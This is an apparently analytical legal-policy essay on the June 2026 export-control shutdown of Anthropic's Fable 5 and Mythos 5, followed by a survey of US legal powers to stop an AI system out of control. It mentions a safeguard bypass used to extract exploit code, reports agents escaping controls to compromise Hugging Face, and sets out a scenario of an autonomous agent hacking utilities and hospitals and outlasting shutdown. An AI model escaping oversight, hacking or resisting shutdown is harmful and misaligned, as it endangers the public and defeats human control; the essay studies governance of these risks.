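In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February and gone to court over the consequences, but it obeyed this order the same evening. It could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

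### From voluntary review to a shutdown

In April Anthropic had announced an earlier model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Donald Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", and the head of the National Security Agency would decide with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before other outsiders got it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

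The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only prevents officials from citing that section as the source of a licensing power, though developers could easily read it as a promise that they would not need permission to release a model. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department did not violate the order when it used export law ten days later.

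Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use the model to find and fix software weaknesses.

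The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for named organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States, along with those organizations' foreign employees. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30.

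| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organizations on the government's list |
| July 1 | The public | The listed organizations, with others under discussion |

When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners would get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a license to supply them.

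### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after it refused. He described what the researchers had obtained as close to a working cyber weapon, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

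Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the bypass had exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities. When it gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that sued the government over the controls on behalf of an Anthropic customer.

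Anthropic has the better evidence on the Amazon report, because it named the models it had tested and the government published no analysis. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had judged inadequate. However, Anthropic reported their opinion after two weeks of negotiation and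 doesn't say what they thought on June 12.

The government had stronger grounds for concern than its evidence about one bypass. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. An official could reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap in those safeguards would find a larger one.

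Hoefer (2026), a government-relations strategist, traces the disagreement in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* to two theories of when to control a model. Under the first, the decision depends on how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which makes Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 close to decisive. Under the second, it depends only on whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks the second theory deserves more respect than its critics give it, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

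But a government that held the second theory would have restricted other models too. Officials reportedly had no plans to do so, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against a company he had already labeled a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected the order was a punishment. But Hegseth's pleasure is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives, and Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the problem fixed and Fable back on sale "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If true, it would have supported the letter's legal basis much better than the Amazon report did.

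### What the letter relied on

Commerce kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and it takes effect immediately. Officials had regularly used these letters to stop American firms from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule on the subject. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method was not new but calls the letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

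The letter cited two sources of authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that these services would have an obvious interest in the models. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and the letter applied equally to Canadians. The letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

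Officials could reply that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, since a Russian agent can open an account from Toronto. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning would justify barring every foreign user from any online product that a hostile intelligence service might want. The Supreme Court ruled against the CDC's eviction ban partly because the authority the agency claimed had no clear limit.

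The letter also relied on a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This clause fits much better than the letter's other source, because a frontier model is plainly an emerging technology and the word "interim" suggests that Congress expected officials to sometimes act before they finished writing a rule.

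Its weakness is procedural. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that, by their reading, the same section requires before officials identify something as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If it had not, they asked what allowed the department to skip it. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters don't need one. He was talking about such letters in general, so his statement leaves open what the emerging-technology clause requires.

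The military-intelligence regulation is quick to use but covers few countries, while the emerging-technology clause could cover the whole world but seems to involve a slower procedure. Both apply only to things that export law already controls, and neither makes the use of a model an export.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped Americans too

Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power over what Americans sell to one another. It applies inside the country mainly through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers an engineer on a work visa, for example, but not citizens or permanent residents. Laboratories and factories can follow it because they know their staff and can check their papers.

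Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to check their nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since the letter also covered foreign nationals in the United States. A customer later said in a complaint that the government gave the company about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company could not have built a nationality check in that time, so the only sure way to exclude foreign nationals was to block all users.

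Lutnick therefore got the two models taken offline, which he had no obvious power to order. A developer that already verified its customers' identities could have kept serving Americans. Because the controls applied to exports and transfers, they did not stop Anthropic from running or training the models itself with American staff.

The order's restrictions applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. The second letter exempted the employees two weeks later.

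Sacks's account suggests that officials understood what would happen. He says they had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, a request unrelated to anyone's nationality. Like the eviction ban, the letter rested on an improvised legal theory, since officials used export law for a purpose it does not mention.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto types a question and Fable 5 sends back an answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what one thinks crossed the border, which could be the model's weights, the answer, or the use of the model.

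The weights are the easiest part of the model to fit into export law. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so sending the weights abroad is much like sending secret designs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees with Rozenshtein that giving a foreign national access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The Biden administration added some weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months, so no published category covered them when the letter went out.

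The regulations' definition of "technology" raises another difficulty. It covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. The government could point out that the definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before it could have referred to AI models.

Even a lawful control on weights would hardly have affected a customer such as a programmer in Toronto, because the weights never leave the servers that run the model. The control would have applied mainly to Anthropic's own foreign staff, while the government's complaint was about what customers could do with the models.

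Treating the model's answers as the export fits that complaint more closely. Export law covers some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information needed to develop or use a controlled item counts as "technology" under that law. If a model gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions may therefore be technology too, and the company would undeniably have released them.

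This theory, however, covers only the dangerous answers. An answer that helps someone draft a contract exports nothing that the law controls. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards let through so many dangerous answers that nothing less would work, and the two sides disagreed on that factual point. The letter also named the two models rather than any kind of answer. The Harvard essay adds that a model's future answers do not exist yet, so access to the model is at most potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

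The letter could work as written only if using the model counts as receiving it. The best argument for this view concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have copied abilities from its models this way, so access to a model can lead to something like possession of it. The government could also argue from the purpose of export law, since a foreign intelligence service that can use a model to attack a power grid gains most of the benefit of stealing the model, wherever the servers are.

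The case against the order starts with BIS's own statements. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting customers abroad use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the supplier transferred no technology or source code. The cloud-computing industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website after the letter went out. BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. Users of Fable 5 see the model's answers but not its weights or underlying code.

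The regulations also contain a close parallel to distillation. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. With enough effort, an expert can work backward from object code to something like the source, but giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. The Harvard essay concludes that if the possibility of slow and imperfect copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it should not make sharing a chatbot's answers one either.

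Congress seems to have shared the older view of remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't already allow this. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an earlier statute means, because legislators sometimes act just to remove a doubt. The bill is more persuasive alongside the advisory opinions, in which BIS had said for years that it did not regulate remote access. OSHA's earlier denial of authority had counted against its vaccine rule in much the same way. Even if enacted, the bill would apply only to technology that export law already controls, so the uncertainty about the models' status would remain.

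The regulations also exempt software that its owner has already published widely, which creates a dilemma for the government. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, a great many people had received it before the letter arrived, and it starts to look like published software. If it doesn't, there was no release to control. The dilemma does not arise for Mythos 5, because only a few selected partners had it.

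Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing on June 15, before anyone outside had seen the letter. His description fits the claims about the models' weights and some of their answers, but the shutdown depended on the claim about remote access, the weakest of the three. Commerce could have built a better case by publishing the technical features that worried it and adding them to a temporary category on the control list, as Mayer Brown suggests. Every developer would then have been subject to the same rule and known what it covered. But this would have taken longer than an evening, and it would not have settled whether remote use is an export.

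### A customer sues and Anthropic does not

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes document-drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 overnight. The company said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model's output was "informational material", which the sanctions laws protect from such restrictions. It asked the court to cancel the letter and said it would seek an immediate injunction, because no later award could make up for time lost in such a fast-moving industry.

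Legion probably had standing, because the government's letter kept its developers from working as before and a ruling could have fixed that. Its position was much stronger than that of AIG's shareholders, whose claim failed because it belonged to the company. But the controls were gone a week after Legion sued, and it dropped the case once its team had the model back. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The government avoided a ruling on that question by ending the controls quickly.

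Anthropic could also have sued, and it had shown in March that it was willing to. One difference in June was that ignoring the letter while a court considered it would have exposed the company to prosecution. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported the threat, citing Bloomberg's copy of the letter. Anthropic would therefore have had to keep the models off while it waited for a judge to rule.

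Negotiation also offered a quicker way to get the models back online. In the California case over the supply-chain label, the court suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic filed its complaint, which was fast for a court. The export controls ended in 18 days without a lawsuit. Both sides wanted a quick end, Anthropic because its best product was off the market and the administration because a long ban would have made customers wary of American AI. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026) noted that the company had thanked the administration for working with it.

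Anthropic also agreed with part of the government's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing had found unacceptably dangerous. The company objected to how Lutnick had acted and asked for a process set out in statute. A lawsuit might have established that the government had no power to block models, even in the cases where Amodei thought it should.

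None of this suggests that Anthropic thought the letter was lawful. The company had an hour and a half to respond under threat of prosecution. Its compliance is good evidence that such threats work on a short deadline, but very weak evidence of how a judge would have ruled.

### The review system that followed

Executive Order 14409 had made government review a choice for developers. After June 12 they had a strong reason to choose it.

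The effect appeared first at OpenAI. On June 26 the company previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while officials worked out a regular process. On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

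Anthropic made promises in return for the end of the controls. Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious use. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Its new filter blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refused more programming requests that were harmless.

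Commerce ends the June 30 letter by warning that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter doesn't define a breach or give the company a right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm had just represented Legion against the government, but this criticism rests on the text of the letter.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government had authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler cited none, but said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Because he was the official in charge of those tools, his frank account of the threat is the best evidence that the review was not fully voluntary.

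On August 4 White House staff met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to go through the finished framework. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is responsible for it.

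The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The June letter had the same limit. R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and Anthropic's servers were one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor the government can switch off the copies.

The framework's text was still secret in the fall. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 13 article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with a foreign government. A developer outside the August meeting could not have answered even the first question, so it could not know whether the government expected to see its next model.

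Adam Conner had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement amounts to licensing. The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the description is hard to dismiss. Officials decide which models need review, examine them before release and help choose the first customers, and a company that goes ahead without them risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Conner's main worry is favoritism. Under secret rules, an administration could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access to a powerful system before an election. There is no sign that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

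An essay for the Cato Institute, which usually takes the opposite side in debates about regulation, made similar complaints about the June letter: the government did not announce it, no developer could have predicted it, and it applied to one company although others sold models with comparable abilities.

The administration's defenders can argue that developers may still lawfully refuse review, which they could not do under an actual licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the executive order the same way, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. A quick, informal system also has advantages when new models appear every few months and Congress has not acted. Conner concedes that the controls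 on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He and Rozenshtein want Congress to write the power into law, with standards and a defined process, and members have since introduced bills to do so.

If a developer refused review and released a model anyway, the Commerce Department would probably have to argue again, as it did on June 12, that answering a prompt is an export. This time, the company might have prepared its lawsuit in advance and be able to tell its American customers from its foreign ones. The review system therefore depends on developers continuing to believe that the government's argument might hold up, or that a fight would hurt them more than a 30-day delay.

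## Ordering the shutdown of an AI system out of control: the powers US officials have now

Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours in June 2026 because it controlled all access to both models. In another emergency, the developer might not be running the dangerous system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines who could stop the system in that case. It concludes that if the government decided tomorrow to cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials "could swiftly do so within the law".

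Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. When a person misuses a system or a machine breaks down, officials can find the owner and order them to act, but in a loss of control the owner may be unable to obey.

### The white paper's scenario

A developer licenses a closed frontier model, one whose weights are not public, to a mid-sized company. The company retrains the model as an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and uses it for commercial cyber operations. It runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, which many customers share. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments labeled as consulting fees.

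The developer's license governs what the company may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot switch the agent off. Suppose that the company and the data center have not switched it off either, and that officials know which building to go to.

This is a fairly easy version of the problem. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system could be running elsewhere before an order arrives.

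### Six steps, from the developer to the power company

The white paper lists the possible responses in order, ending with the least precise and most costly. The times below are rough estimates based on the June shutdown and ordinary court procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Who could order it now | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, company using the agent | No one, under any general federal law | Weeks, in the scenario |
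| 2. Disconnect the agent and cancel its access voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | No one; the step is voluntary | Hours, if they agree |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | No one clearly; Commerce managed it once through export law | Hours, but impossible for this developer |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | A court | Hours if the operator agrees, probably days if not |
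| 5. Cut the network connections by order | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | A court; possibly the President | Days or longer |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator | A court; possibly the Energy Secretary in a narrow case | Days or longer |

The first three steps depend almost entirely on the companies. Some developers are preparing for them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". No general federal law requires developers to have such procedures or lets an agency order their use. The export-control letter of June 2026 worked on a developer that was serving its own models, but the developer in the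 scenario would have nothing to switch off. The DPA is also poorly suited to ordering a halt, because it is a law for increasing supply.

Officials would therefore start by asking the company for help. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* finds that the US response still depends largely on voluntary cooperation between government and business. Some affected organizations do not want to share information because they fear legal liability. The company in the scenario would have more reason than most to fear it, because admitting its agent was responsible could bring lawsuits from several hundred victims.

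The data center's operator is better placed to end the emergency, because it can often shut down one customer's machines and leave the others running. Its contract may allow this when a customer breaks the law. But if the operator acts on an official's phone call and the official is wrong, the customer may sue. A court order removes most of that risk. Colgan and colleagues call the courts "the realistic route" to a shutdown when private firms do not act voluntarily.

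Cutting the building's network connections requires many more firms to cooperate. Several carriers may serve the building, and an order that leaves out one of them may leave the building connected. Colgan and colleagues call the legal powers for this step "ill-suited, untested, or both".

A utility can physically disconnect a building, but it generally has a duty to serve its customers, and the rules on cutting them off mostly deal with unpaid bills and unsafe equipment. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid law was not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently, or where events inside a computing facility endanger people thousands of miles away.

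Even a valid order to the utility might not stop the AI system. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The order would also have to cover the generators, which usually belong to the operator, who has not acted. It would also cut power to every other customer in the building.

### IEEPA: the need for a foreign interest

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey, cites a count in which IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared since 1976. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. The President may then regulate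 or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order can take effect the day the President signs it.

If the company in the scenario were foreign, the President could use IEEPA to freeze its property and forbid the data center to do business with it, and the operator would have to stop hosting the agent. IEEPA probably does not apply if an American company runs the agent in an American building for American clients. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) finds the same gap in the law on AI investment, where federal powers are extensive but do not cover domestic deals with no foreign party.

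The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a set of proposals written during the Biden administration, suggests a way around this. If a model trains or runs on foreign-made chips, the threat it poses might have a substantial foreign source, even if an American company built it and uses it at home. The center offered this only as a theory for officials to explore, and it is a weak one. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the theory would cover nearly every frontier model. Using foreign-made equipment also doesn't make the threat itself foreign. And the theory addresses only one of the two requirements, since a foreign manufacturer normally keeps no interest in a chip it has sold.

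IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is unclear whether the exemption covers sending a model's weights abroad. A company could also argue that a model's output is information, as Legion LegalTech did when it lost access to Fable 5. In the scenario, the government could convincingly reply that it was stopping break-ins rather than the flow of ideas. That argument would be weaker if the model were dangerous because of what it told people.

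The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, does only limited damage to IEEPA here. It depended on the meaning of "regulate", whereas an order to stop hosting a foreign company's agent would rely on "prohibit", which is also in the statute. But the six justices who rejected the tariffs would probably be just as reluctant to let the government treat a domestic incident as foreign because the chips involved were imported.

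A shutdown order of doubtful legality might still work, because it has to last only until officials have secured the machines. The tariffs likewise stayed in effect while importers challenged them in court.

### Emergency powers over communications

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is easier to trigger, since the danger need not come from abroad. The President has to proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some other national emergency, and consider the action necessary for national security or defense. The President may then close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. As with IEEPA, this could happen within a day.

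Computers emit such radiation, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of a device could arguably cover most of the servers and data centers that developers use for AI. The Center for American Progress also reads the section as covering smartphones. But the President may close a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added devices to the section in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers would navigate by radio signals.

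That condition is the section's weakest point. The government could argue that an AI system able to plan a route is a navigational aid, but a judge would probably see that as wordplay. The Institute says that applying the section to AI would be unprecedented, and it doubts that any president will do so.

The next clause, section 606(d), suits a data center better because it lets the President close wire communication facilities, but it applies only during a state or threat of war involving the United States. A company's runaway agent would not meet that condition unless officials had reason to think a foreign government was behind it.

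### Emergency powers over the grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary give orders during a war or an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity. The Secretary can act without notice or a hearing, so an order could come within hours. But the section authorizes orders to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, and does not mention disconnecting anyone.

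Officials have recently stretched this power, but always to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Donald Trump has had the Energy Department use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. The D.C. Circuit has been considering a challenge to one such order, which halted the closure of two generating units at the last moment, according to E&E News' *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers*.

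In another order, closer to the scenario, the Energy Secretary on May 18, 2026 allowed PJM, which runs the country's largest regional grid, to direct data centers to run their backup generators. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that PJM may do this only as a last resort, when rolling blackouts are likely or under way. A power shutdown would require federal control over equipment inside a data center, and the order is a precedent for that. But it is a poor precedent for switching the equipment off, because it was meant to relieve a power shortage and the scenario involves none.

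Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits better. It lets the Energy Secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid once the President declares a grid security emergency in writing. A malicious electronic attack on systems that the grid depends on can justify a declaration. The agent in the scenario has broken into utilities, so if it endangered the grid itself, the Secretary could arguably order the building disconnected as a protective measure.

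That argument depends on what the agent has attacked, because Section 215A protects the reliability of the high-voltage system. It would not cover an agent that had broken only into hospitals, and it might not cover a data center that gets its power from a local distribution company.

### Asking a judge

The government can seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without a declared emergency or a foreign interest. It has to show that someone is breaking or about to break a law that lets a judge step in. One federal statute allows the Attorney General to sue to stop wire fraud, and the agent in the scenario is collecting false consulting fees over the internet. The Justice Department used that statute in 2011 against Coreflood, a criminal network of infected computers. A federal judge in Connecticut issued a temporary order that let the government replace the network's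 command servers and send the infected computers a command to stop running the malware.

A judge can grant such an order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the government shows that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Most of the delay would come earlier, while officials worked out who was running the agent and gathered evidence connecting it to the break-ins. Heatmap reports the white paper's warning that disconnecting the agent under a court order might take so long that a copy would already be running elsewhere.

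The weakest point of this route is that fraud requires a person with intent. The company did not mean its agent to defraud anyone, and a court cannot give orders to software. The government's best reply is that if the company and the data center operator keep the agent running after officials have told them what is happening, they do so knowingly and by choice. No court has had to decide this, and a cautious judge might want to hear from both companies before issuing an order.

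The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could act without proving intent, because it has power over unfair business practices that are likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the commission has reached settlements requiring companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. But those settlements came out of ordinary cases, and the Institute cites commentators who call the commission's power an "awkward tool" for serious national security risks.

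Investigators could also ask for a warrant to seize the servers as property used in a crime. This may be the quickest way to stop an AI agent on known machines, because the FBI could remove them without the operator's help. At first, officials probably could not tell whether the agent was acting on its own or a criminal was directing it, and that uncertainty would make the warrant easier to get.

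### The 2024 survey and what has changed

The Institute for Law & AI ranked existing powers by how useful and realistic they seemed. The DPA came first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. The Institute put IEEPA among the promising laws and section 606(c) in a weaker group, along with foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, and laws on copyright, antitrust, and biological and chemical weapons. The list did not include electricity law.

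The ranking is only a rough guide to which laws would help in an emergency, because the Institute was looking for laws that could support a system for tracking and licensing AI. A funding condition might work well for that purpose but be useless when an agent has to be stopped immediately. Even for licensing, the Institute concluded that existing law could not fully support such a system.

Several of its entries have since changed. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the reporting requirement for developers ended. Biden's order had also led to a proposed rule under IEEPA that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Massey thinks the revocation will make it harder for the government to track the most capable models until a new order replaces Biden's. Losing the reports also matters for a shutdown, because officials cannot serve a shutdown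 order until they know who is running a system and where. But the reports would have helped only partly, because they covered training and very large computing clusters, and an agent can run on much less computing power.

Export controls, by contrast, proved more powerful than their record in 2024 suggested. The Institute expected new uses of them, and the Commerce Department found one in June 2026. Two months later, the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) said the rules for such a shutdown were still ambiguous or unknown to anyone outside the negotiations. The government has also used its purchasing power to put pressure on a developer, as the Institute thought it might, but it did so to try to make Anthropic drop restrictions rather than add them.

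### Deciding that a system is out of control

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail and leave officials with no option but to cut the power. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, its own systems may be compromised, or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. New legal powers would do little to speed up that agreement.

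RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers had no common framework for analyzing such incidents, and developers' safety policies differed on when to escalate. Detection relied on tests before a model's release and on developers' monitoring afterward, with little independent evaluation.

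These gaps would also weaken the government's case in court. A judge considering an urgent request will want evidence that serious harm is imminent, and a President's declaration of emergency is easier to defend if it applies a test that experts had already agreed on. Without such a test, the government would have to invent a standard and argue the same day that the facts met it.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want governments to protect employees who report concerns and to consider making developers report AI risks and incidents. They also advise developers to rehearse their procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These steps would help officials decide sooner whether to shut down a system, but they leave open how officials would carry out a shutdown if the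 companies refused. Colgan and colleagues see the same gap in current policy proposals, which they say concentrate on who should decide to stop a system.

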